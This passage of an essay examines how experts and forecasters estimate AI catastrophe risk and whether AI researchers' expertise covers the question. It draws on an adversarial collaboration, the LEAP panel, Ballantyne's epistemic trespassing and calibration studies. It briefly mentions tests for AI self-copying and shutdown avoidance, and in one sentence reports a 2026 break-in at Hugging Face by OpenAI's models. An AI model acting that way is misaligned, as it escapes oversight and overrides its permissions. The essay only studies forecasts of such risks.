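Before the project, the concerned group's estimate was 250 times as high as the sceptics', and afterwards it was still about 170 times as high. Many participants said the arguments they heard had not caused the change.

This is much stronger evidence than Field's survey about whether sceptics are simply unfamiliar with the case for worry. These sceptics had spent about two working weeks on that case and could explain it, but they still put the danger at roughly one in a thousand. The concerned participants knew the sceptics' case equally well and kept their estimate at one in five. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary researchers, who may never have thought about the subject and might be easier to persuade than people recruited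 for their opposing views.

#### The questions that divided them

The participants searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would most change their estimates for 2100. In an invented example, a concerned participant whose estimate is 20% might think a certain event is as likely as not to occur, and expect to raise her estimate to 26% if it does and lower it to 14% if it doesn't. She knows her estimate will change by six points but not in which direction. If she knew the direction, she should already have changed her estimate.

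One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments didn't impress the sceptics, but they would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be relieved if several more years of progress passed without one. But the participants' forecasts implied that answering one of the strongest questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points).

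The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was at least close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted. It would be worth asking the same 22 people for new estimates.

Other topics common in public debate, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, were weak cruxes. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. An answer that changed one group's views would therefore often have left the other's unchanged. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

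Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that physical abilities would matter as well as cognitive ones, or that many uncommon tasks would still need people.

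The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. Part of this agreement comes from the broader list of outcomes, so it doesn't mean that sceptics simply expect extinction to happen later. But the sceptics' forecasts do show that someone can have a p(doom) of 0.12% for this century without being confident that AI will turn out well.

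The groups reasoned from different precedents. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the arrival of humans, who drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. The concerned were also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps. One reader of the report suggested that this may reflect what each side has to show rather than a difference in taste, since someone who expects the future to resemble the past can simply cite the past, but someone who expects a break has to explain how it would happen. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them, and that failing to persuade people with a record of good forecasts should count heavily against such an argument. This reply is weakened by the fact that those people were also the most surprised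 by AI's progress.

### A standing panel of 339 experts

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three monthly surveys. The panel then had 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and good reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat questions to track how the same people's views change.

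People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the main results hardly changed. The weights can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how much a person enjoys thinking about the future.

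#### Doubt within experts and disagreement between them

For quantities such as electricity use, LEAP asks each expert for a middle estimate and for a lower and an upper one, with a 25% chance of a result below the lower and a 25% chance of one above the upper. This makes it possible to compare how unsure each expert is with how much the experts disagree:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

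Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance within each forecast and the variance between them are both 25, so each accounts for half of the total. Across all LEAP questions of this type, 49% of the variation was within experts and 51% was between them. In the panel's actual forecasts of working hours for 2030, the middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, and the typical expert's own middle range was almost the same, from 9% to 28%.

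The average expert on the panel is therefore far from certain, but her own uncertainty accounts for only about half of the variation in the group. In the invented example, an expert who considered the other equally well informed would have a reason to widen her standard deviation from 5 points to about 7. An expert who doesn't widen it is either overconfident or has reason to think she knows better. Murphy and colleagues caution that combining everyone's forecasts isn't always the best remedy, because a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts can be badly calibrated. The even split between individual uncertainty and disagreement among experts also doesn't extend to p(doom), where the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration disagreed far more.

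#### A share of the panel reported as a probability

Early coverage of LEAP emphasised that its experts expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. This claim came partly from a question that described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a useful assistant, in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one it can surpass the best human minds and workers. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

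The experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The 23% for "rapid" is therefore an expected share of votes, which could be higher or lower than the probability that rapid progress occurs. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if she expects that share of panellists to exaggerate it. Another could give the same answer because she sees a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that every panellist would choose "rapid", and no chance that anyone would choose it otherwise.

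Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* raised the problem, and a blogger called titotal published a full explanation. The institute then revised both the report and the announcement. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* also objects to offering panellists only three scenarios. Even the slow one includes AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, so a panellist who expected less than that had no suitable answer.

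The error did not affect the questions about electricity, work or mathematics. It matters because people quoted the 23% figure as evidence that experts thought the AI companies' forecasts were probably wrong.

#### Revisions in 2026

LEAP's eighth survey, from April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. Over the nine months of rapid AI progress between the surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier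 answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

Superforecasters no longer predict slower AI progress than experts on every question. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the middle date if that happens. The superforecasters gave the same probability and a middle date of 2047. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Forecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 may have learned from that mistake.

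Even so, the new forecasts soon looked cautious. The median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel had made a similar mistake before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that by the time of a survey in late 2025, AI's benchmark results had already outpaced most near-term forecasts.

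### LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe

In its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked panellists how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people but could leave most of humanity alive. Panellists gave one set of probabilities assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The medians for experts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

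| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the typical expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

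Most panellists did expect a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters' median was 70%, and the public's was 35%. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about this event, although they had been much less worried about extinction in 2022, which suggests that people with a low p(doom) can still think AI is dangerous.

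Asking the panel about each scenario separately distinguishes disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how dangerous that progress would be. By 2030, the panel will know how fast AI progressed.

### Scoring a forecast about mathematics

One of LEAP's questions has effectively been answered years before its deadline. In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven problems the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance of success by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

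Those with low forecasts argued that solving the problems would take deep new concepts and that AI could only apply known techniques. One cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about them. Those with high forecasts cited AI's gold medals at the Olympiad and Hassabis's statement in January 2025 that his company, working with a team of mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems.

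On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours. In November AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert had put the chance of at least one such result by 2030 at 20%.

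The question's formal answer depends on the Clay institute, which must report that someone has found a solution. A majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without it. Clay waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so a prize for the Navier–Stokes proof could not come before September 2028. A report that the solution is correct could come sooner. Assuming that Clay gives one before the end of 2030, these are the Brier scores for the 2030 question:

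| Forecast for 2030 | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of experts | 10% or less | 0.81 or more |
| Median expert | 20% | 0.64 |
| Highest quarter of experts | 50% or more | 0.25 or less |

The 10% forecast for 2027 is harder to score. Some panellists gave low numbers for the earlier dates because of Clay's waiting period, not because they doubted AI. If Clay announces nothing before 2028, a forecaster who wrongly thought AI incapable of such work would still score almost perfectly on that question.

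A score of 0.64 is bad, but a single event is a poor test of calibration. It is stronger evidence when combined with the results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad, and the forecasts of late 2025 and spring 2026, because all these forecasts were too cautious. The pattern is somewhat exaggerated, since forecasts that were too cautious tend to be scored first. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can be scored as soon as it happens, but if it doesn't happen, the forecast can't be scored until 2030 is over.

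If experts have been underestimating AI's speed, their own answers imply that they have also been underestimating its danger. The panel's median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If the events of 2026 led an expert who accepts those estimates to move 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, her overall estimate would rise by 0.2 × (10% − 2%), or 1.6 points. That would be a large change for someone who started at 3%, but her estimate would still be far from Yampolskiy's. To get close to his, she would have to reject the 10% estimate as too low, and faster proofs in mathematics are not evidence against it.

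## Whether the outcomes of AI lie within an AI researcher's expertise

The LEAP panel underestimated how soon AI would solve a famous problem in mathematics, even though that question was only about what AI can do. Forecasts of extinction and judgments about how to prevent it also involve politics and ethics, so a researcher's knowledge of machine learning may cover only part of what she feels sure about.

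### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. Later he claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, and Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses him as a leading example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne's argument has five steps:

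1. A field is a set of questions, and it can be much narrower than a university department.
2. An expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well.
3. An expert who moves to another field often lacks its evidence, its skills or both.
4. Judging without them is unreliable, so anyone who does it and gets the right answer has been lucky.
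5. An expert who realises that she has judged in this way has a reason to be less confident, unless she has good grounds for thinking her case is an exception.

An expert in this sense can be wrong. Ballantyne counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of Newton's views were mistaken. Ballantyne objects to experts who confidently answer another field's questions, but not to those who only explore them. He leaves open how much less confident they should be, which matters a great deal when estimates run from 0.01% to 99%.

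Pauling's campaign against atomic weapons also took him beyond chemistry, which can explain what is in fallout but not whether states will keep a treaty, but Ballantyne doesn't list the campaign as trespassing. It is easy to overlook trespassing when we think the trespasser was right.

### A question for several fields

Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, because palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers each have part of the evidence. Answering "Will AI cause human extinction, and what may be done to prevent it?" takes expertise from an even wider range of fields.

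| Part of the question | Fields it calls on |
|---|---|
| When could AI outperform people at nearly everything? | Machine learning, economics, forecasting |
| Would such systems pursue aims nobody intended, and could people stop them? | Machine learning, computer security, philosophy |
| Would companies and states race or hold back? | Economics, political science, history |
| Could AI kill everyone, or take control for good? | Machine learning, biology, military studies, political science |
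| How likely is the whole sequence? | Forecasting, statistics |
| What may anyone do to prevent it, and at whose expense? | Ethics, law, economics, political science |

Even a deliberately simple case for worry draws on several of these fields. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2021 essay in which Alex Flint reduces the case to four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have brought grave danger in the past, companies add to the risk by deploying AI for profit and without coordination, and it is prudent to take precautions. Only the first premise is mainly about machine learning.

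Some forecasts of how AI systems will behave also depend on philosophy. Some optimists expect a superintelligence to be kind because they think greater intelligence would make it more ethical. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) point out in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* that this assumes that there are moral truths, that the system could know them, and that knowing them would move it to act. Philosophers dispute all three assumptions, and a degree in computer science doesn't help much in judging them.

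The COVID-19 pandemic raised a similar problem. According to Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically be unable to judge whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its harms. Even specialists struggle to estimate such harms. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, but also evidence that total mortality tends to fall during a recession. It is at least as hard to count the deaths that slowing the AI industry would cause or prevent, which is a problem for Andreessen's claim that any slowing will cause deaths. Yudkowsky's claim that states should accept some risk of nuclear war raises questions about deterrence, which are just as far from computer science.

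### Defences of crossing into another field

An expert can defend her confidence by showing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as Ballantyne does with astrology. Tetlock's finding that political experts forecast poorly doesn't let an AI researcher dismiss political science in the same way. It is no reason to trust an outsider's forecast of what states will do, and it should make everyone less sure. Outsiders can also easily be wrong about which fields are worthless. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning 2018) describes research in which the people who dismissed scientists as untrustworthy or incompetent were overwhelmingly those who lacked a basic knowledge of scientific method. A sceptic needs to have read a good deal of AI safety research before calling it mere speculation.

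Yampolskiy could instead argue that evidence from his own field settles the matter. If permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, no fact about politics will make it possible. Ballantyne doubts that people often have such decisive evidence on a disputed question, because producing it would normally end the dispute. That reply is weaker here than usual, since most of Field's respondents had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", and people can't be persuaded by an argument they haven't heard. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew the arguments and remained unconvinced. Hinton and Bengio have surely heard LeCun's argument that progress is gradual, and they remain unconvinced too. Even a proof that control is impossible wouldn't show that anyone will build a superintelligence, or that it would kill us.

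A third possibility is that an expert's skills carry over to the new field, as they sometimes do. In an experiment that Ballantyne describes, schoolboys shot at a target under water. When the experimenters changed its depth, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had not. But people also apply old skills where they don't belong. When experimenters told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. A researcher used to extending trends in benchmark scores could make a subtler version of this mistake by trying to predict an arms race the same way.

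The usual way to tell whether a person's skills have carried over to a new field is to check their record there. Ballantyne compares an expert without such a record to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson but has never studied it. Grace and colleagues write that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make educated guesses, which they would combine with economic analysis, trends in computer hardware and the views of skilled forecasters. This modest claim seems right for questions about AI's progress, but it offers less support to a researcher who is sure what governments will do.

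Ballantyne may still draw the borders between fields too sharply, because fields overlap and people learn from the other specialists they work with. An engineer who has spent years at an AI company may have watched managers choose between another safety test and an earlier launch. Although she isn't an economist, she knows something about how firms behave under competition, and describing it shouldn't count as trespassing. Her experience is a reason to listen to her about the next model's release, but not about whether China would honour a treaty.

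Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, agree that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think an outsider also needs a sense of when to defer, and to whom, and that this sense comes mostly from long experience in a field. A computer scientist could read twenty good papers on arms control and still not know which findings specialists distrust.

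### Misusing the public's trust

Ballantyne treats trespassing mainly as a fault in how an expert forms beliefs. DiPaolo (2021) argues in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* that it is a social wrong, in which experts abuse their authority and ignore how vulnerable novices are. A lay listener may have good reason to trust a famous researcher about neural networks, but can't easily tell when the researcher has moved on to a subject he knows no better than the listener does.

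On DiPaolo's account, an AI researcher who gives extinction a 99% chance in an anonymous survey seems to do little wrong, while one who says the same on television as a professor may do a great deal of wrong. Ballantyne would ask both to be less confident. The two accounts work better together, since DiPaolo's covers people who mislead the public without being sure of anything, and Ballantyne's covers people who are unreasonably sure but never tell anyone.

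Experts could say where their expertise ends, but this can be difficult and may not be enough. In *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, one scientist was troubled by colleagues who "fluidly move across boundaries" without saying so. Yet the scientists found it hard to say where one area of expertise stops and another begins. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses don't avoid trespassing merely by adding that they aren't speaking as experts on some point. Jurors and television audiences may remember an expert's credentials but forget the disclaimer. Hinton has said that anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe is making a wild guess, but newspapers repeat his numbers far more often than that caveat.

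### Who assigns the territory

People on both sides accuse each other of making claims outside their expertise. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy lists "wrong experts" among the types of sceptic, because knowing how to develop AI isn't the same as knowing how to make it safe. Some sceptics reply that safety researchers who don't write code are unqualified. *Deceptive AI Ecosystems* (2023) accuses AI experts of straying into the study of cognition when they exaggerate what systems such as ChatGPT can do. It also claims that the architecture of such systems doesn't capture reasoning. AI's recent proofs in mathematics have made that claim hard to defend, so people who accuse others of lacking expertise may themselves be wrong about the subject.

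In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on his economics blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith asks who has the right to settle such disputes. He argues that expertise in practice means belonging to a community whose members recognise one another as experts. This works well in chemistry, where experts can make things happen that cranks can't. In other fields, a group may occupy a subject without the knowledge it claims, which Smith calls "epistemic squatting". His examples are string theorists, who he says falsely promised for years that their theory would be testable, and a school of macroeconomists whose models bore little resemblance to reality.

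Smith's worry applies to both groups that might claim expertise on extinction. AI safety researchers mostly judge one another's work, and so do the machine learning researchers who dismiss AI safety research. The two groups also reason differently. Field quotes the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from the problems of existing systems, from a philosophical one, which considers very advanced systems in the abstract. Either group can test some of its claims on today's models, but neither can show that it knows the eventual outcome of AI, as a chemist could show for a reaction.

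Smith also thinks Ballantyne neglects the benefits of outsiders. He cites a study of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters, in which each group came up with more novel ideas for getting the other two to wear safety gear than for getting its own members to. During the pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks when health authorities were advising against them, and the authorities later changed their advice. Ballantyne already allows for most of these benefits by leaving people free to explore other fields. The examples are good reasons to let outsiders speak, but weaker reasons for outsiders to be confident, because a novel idea isn't necessarily correct and researchers could test masks within months.

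Perhaps no established field specializes in the question of extinction, and everyone who answers it is an outsider. If so, calling someone a "trespasser" wouldn't help us decide whom to listen to. Ballantyne's argument would still apply, because he compares what a person knows with what the question requires, and that comparison doesn't depend on whether any field specializes in the question. He suspects that "we must trespass to answer most important questions". But the usual advice to defer to experts would be useless. Medical researchers could test Pauling's claims and correct him, but no comparable group of specialists could correct an AI researcher who is overconfident that extinction will or won't happen.

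### Silence, doubt and joint work

If AI researchers kept silent until they had mastered five other fields, people who know even less would decide what to do. Their silence would also favour whatever is already happening. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), argues that we need an exceedingly strong case to set aside a possible existential risk, so we should be sceptical of experts who are too dismissive, even those in the field. This is a good argument for investigating the danger and taking precautions, but it doesn't make a high estimate of the risk any more accurate. It also applies to drastic remedies, so anyone who proposes accepting a risk of nuclear war should need a very strong case too.

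Doubt about one's own argument has a large effect on extreme estimates. Suppose an optimist's reasoning gives a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. She allows a one in ten chance that it fails because of something another field knows, and in that case she would put the risk at 10%. Her overall estimate should then be

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%,

about a hundred times what she started with. The same allowance would bring a pessimist down from 99% to about 90%. The 10% is an invented figure, and a sceptic could choose a lower one. With 10%, though, the optimist could keep an overall estimate of 0.01% only if she thought the chance of a failure was no more than about one in a thousand. The pessimist could stay at 99% only if he thought it was no more than about one in ninety, even if catastrophe were certain whenever his argument was sound. Someone who already estimated 10% wouldn't need to change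 the number, though she might hold it less firmly.

Experts can also make narrower claims. Ballantyne lets them say what follows if another field establishes something. A machine learning researcher could say, "If a company trains a system of this kind, no method we now have will reliably control it." An ethicist who knows little about machine learning could say, "If building it carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, nobody may build it without their consent." (Whether anyone is an expert on such moral claims is a separate dispute.) She would be trespassing if she then adopted Yampolskiy's 99% because his argument struck her as better than LeCun's. Levy argues that an outsider who picks a side in a lasting dispute between experts is already judging a matter beyond her competence. An ethicist would make the same mistake if she assumed that the risk was negligible and told the public to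 concentrate on present harms.

Someone still has to put the narrower claims together. Ballantyne advises experts never to trespass alone, and to test their answers on colleagues from the other fields involved. He admits that an outsider may not know whether such a colleague is typical of her field. For example, a computer scientist who expects catastrophe can easily find a political scientist who agrees with him, but he may not know whether most political scientists do. LEAP partly solves this by putting the same questions to economists, policy specialists and computer scientists, although answering the same questions is different from working on them together.

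Political scientists and computer scientists need each other's knowledge to estimate the risk from superintelligence, so they can't each produce a probability separately for someone else to multiply. Suppose political scientists estimate the chance that a state builds superintelligence, and computer scientists estimate the chance that it would be fatal once built. The danger depends partly on who builds it, how much of a hurry they are in and whether they would stop after a warning. The computer scientists therefore need to know what kind of builder the political scientists expect, and the political scientists need to know what kind of warning there would be.

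## Studies of specialists' confidence inside and outside their field

Ballantyne's argument is about how confident specialists should be when a question goes beyond their field. Psychologists have measured how confident specialists actually are, and much of the overconfidence they found was within the specialists' own fields. This doesn't fit the view that experts are reliable inside their field and reckless outside it.

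### Twenty years of political forecasts

The best-known track record comes from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years, and asked them about events both inside and outside their specialties. A typical question offered three outcomes. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Participants rated how likely each outcome was on a scale from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. (A summary of one of Tetlock's talks by the Long Now Foundation (2007) gives the total as 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC gives more than 82,000. Three ratings per forecast would make 84,000, so the two figures probably count the same answers in different ways.)

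The experts in Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* were about equally accurate inside and outside their specialties, and those with more years of experience did no better than the rest. Collins concludes in a review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, that knowing a subject raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident".

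Tetlock's results give only limited reason to think that an AI researcher could forecast what governments will do as well as a specialist could, because even the questions outside his experts' fields were about politics and economics. A scholar of the Middle East who forecasts a Canadian election is much closer to their own field than a computer scientist who forecasts an arms race. Ballantyne and Dunning note that skills are less likely to transfer the further a person moves from what they know. Tetlock's study hints at this, because Berkeley undergraduates also answered some of the questions, and Collins calls their performance "truly woeful". General familiarity with world affairs seems to have helped a good deal, though specialising within the subject seems to have added almost nothing.

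How the experts thought affected their accuracy more than what they knew. Tetlock borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and combine them. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that this distinction was the strongest correlate of accuracy in the study. On one combined score, where higher is better, hedgehogs got −0.025, while a "chimp", Tetlock's name for a forecaster who treats all outcomes as equally likely, got −0.01. Foxes did better than hedgehogs. In the book, hedgehogs did worst of all on long-range forecasts within their own specialty, presumably because they knew enough there to make almost any fact fit their theory.

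Tetlock's result is a reason to doubt near-certainty that rests on a single theory, but it can't show which theory is false. It is an average over thousands of forecasts, most of them about elections, growth rates and similar questions. A person with one big idea can do badly on such questions and still be right about the one that matters most, and an average gives that success very little weight. Calling Yudkowsky a hedgehog would therefore be a weak argument against his view that a superintelligence would have aims we didn't choose. The same applies to LeCun and his view that today's systems are a long way from real intelligence.

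Overcoming Bias also reports a mild negative correlation between experts' fame and their accuracy. Moderates did somewhat better than extremists on most of Tetlock's opinion scales. Perhaps journalists prefer bold forecasters, or perhaps attention makes people bolder. Because the correlation is mild, fame gives the public only a slight reason to discount Hinton or LeCun.

### Weather forecasters, doctors and currency traders

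Some professionals are well calibrated. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed that the probabilities of rain given by weather forecasters closely matched how often it rained, and ten years later Gideon Keren found that expert bridge players were good at judging their chances of making a contract. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites both studies as evidence that extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence. Someone who forecasts rain every day learns within 24 hours whether it fell. After a year she has 365 results, enough to notice if it rains on only half the days when she forecasts a 70% chance.

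Doctors get much less help from experience. They often never hear whether a patient they sent home recovered or got worse and saw someone else, and a treated patient who recovers might have recovered anyway. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead found that physicians greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. The physicians may have done this partly out of caution, since missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. A researcher who warns about AI could overestimate the probability of a harm for the same reason, and might not notice that they were confusing how likely it is with how bad it would be to miss.

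Frequent feedback does not always make experts' confidence accurate. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviews earlier studies of professionals who gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true value. When experts and sophisticated novices predicted exchange rates a day and a week ahead, their ranges contained the true rate between 40% and 56% of the time. Currency forecasters see the real rate every day, but they may have no one who records their ranges and shows them how often they missed. Weather forecasters, by contrast, publish probabilities, which are easy to score.

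Auditors in the same review were much better calibrated. Their 98% ranges for account balances in financial statements contained the true value 93% of the time. Auditing experience may have had little to do with this, because the experimenters had trained them in probability in detail and let them revise their answers. The true value still fell outside their ranges 7% of the time, three and a half times the 2% they expected, so a small error in a probability near certainty can be a large error in the odds.

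An AI researcher who expects a change in the training process to improve a model can often find out within days whether she is right, and over several years this feedback should make her a better judge of such changes. It gives her no practice in judging whether humanity would survive a superintelligence, which nobody can practise because the event would happen at most once. Her confidence about that question may still grow with her successes in engineering, and she has no results on it that could correct her.

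### Why experts miss as often as novices

To compare experts with novices directly, McKenzie and colleagues recruited 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) and 43 information technology (IT) professionals, most of them in California. Everyone answered 40 questions, half about UCSD and half about the IT industry, by giving a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. The students were the experts on questions about the university, such as what percentage of UCSD students were graduate students, and the professionals were the experts on the industry. Because each group served as the novices for the other's subject, differences in age or education between the groups could not easily be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

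The instructions told participants to expect about four misses in 40. In fact they missed more than half.

| 90% ranges that contained the true value | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about percentages | 44% | 41% |
| Questions about quantities | 43% | 36% |

On percentages, the difference between experts and novices was too small to be statistically reliable. Yet the experts' answers were better in two respects. The middle of their ranges was closer to the truth, and the ranges were narrower. These improvements worked against each other. A range with midpoint m and width g contains the true value t only if

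|t − m| ≤ g/2.

Suppose the true figure is 50%. A novice estimates 10% to 40%. The midpoint is off by 25 points and the range extends only 15 points to either side of it, so the novice misses the true figure. An expert estimates 30% to 45%. Her knowledge halves the error in her midpoint, to 12.5 points, but she also gives a range half as wide, extending only 7.5 points to either side, so she misses too.

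On quantities, experts had a modestly higher hit rate than students. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the large numbers in the IT questions, whose true values averaged over 27 billion. Students made large errors on these questions and didn't widen their ranges enough. The researchers expect experts and novices usually to have similar hit rates, as the earlier study of exchange rates found. But that study did not find narrower ranges among experts, so the explanation for similar hit rates is less well supported than the finding itself.

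The results on the percentage questions are fairly reassuring about experts who leave their field. When the professionals answered questions about the university, which only one of them had attended, they gave wider ranges than the students did. They seem to have recognised that they knew less, and they were no more overconfident than on questions about their own field. But the university was plainly an unfamiliar subject to them. An AI researcher who is asked whether AI will end humanity may not feel that she has left her field, because the question is about AI.

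McKenzie's team asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected experts' ranges to contain the truth 75% of the time, but the actual figure was 44%. They were nearly right about novices, predicting 48% against an actual 41%. So a television audience that hears a specialist give a confident, narrow forecast may allow for some overconfidence, but much too little.

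#### A defence of narrow ranges

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author offer a kinder explanation of why people's ranges are too narrow. People who give estimates want to be informative as well as right, and widening a range makes it more likely to be right but less informative. For example, it is certainly true that the population of the UK is between one million and one billion, but saying so is useless. In a similar example from McKenzie and colleagues, a house sells for $525,000. Many people would think an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 better than one of $200,000 to $800,000, although only the second contains the price.

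This may well be how people think, and it makes the experts look less foolish, but it doesn't make their ranges safe to use. A company that builds a factory for the sales its marketing staff are "90% sure" of will run short if such ranges are right only 44% of the time. Governments face the same problem with p(doom). If a researcher says 99% because a bold claim tells people more than a cautious one, the number is useful as communication, but an official who puts it into a calculation will get the wrong answer.

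### Claiming knowledge of things that don't exist

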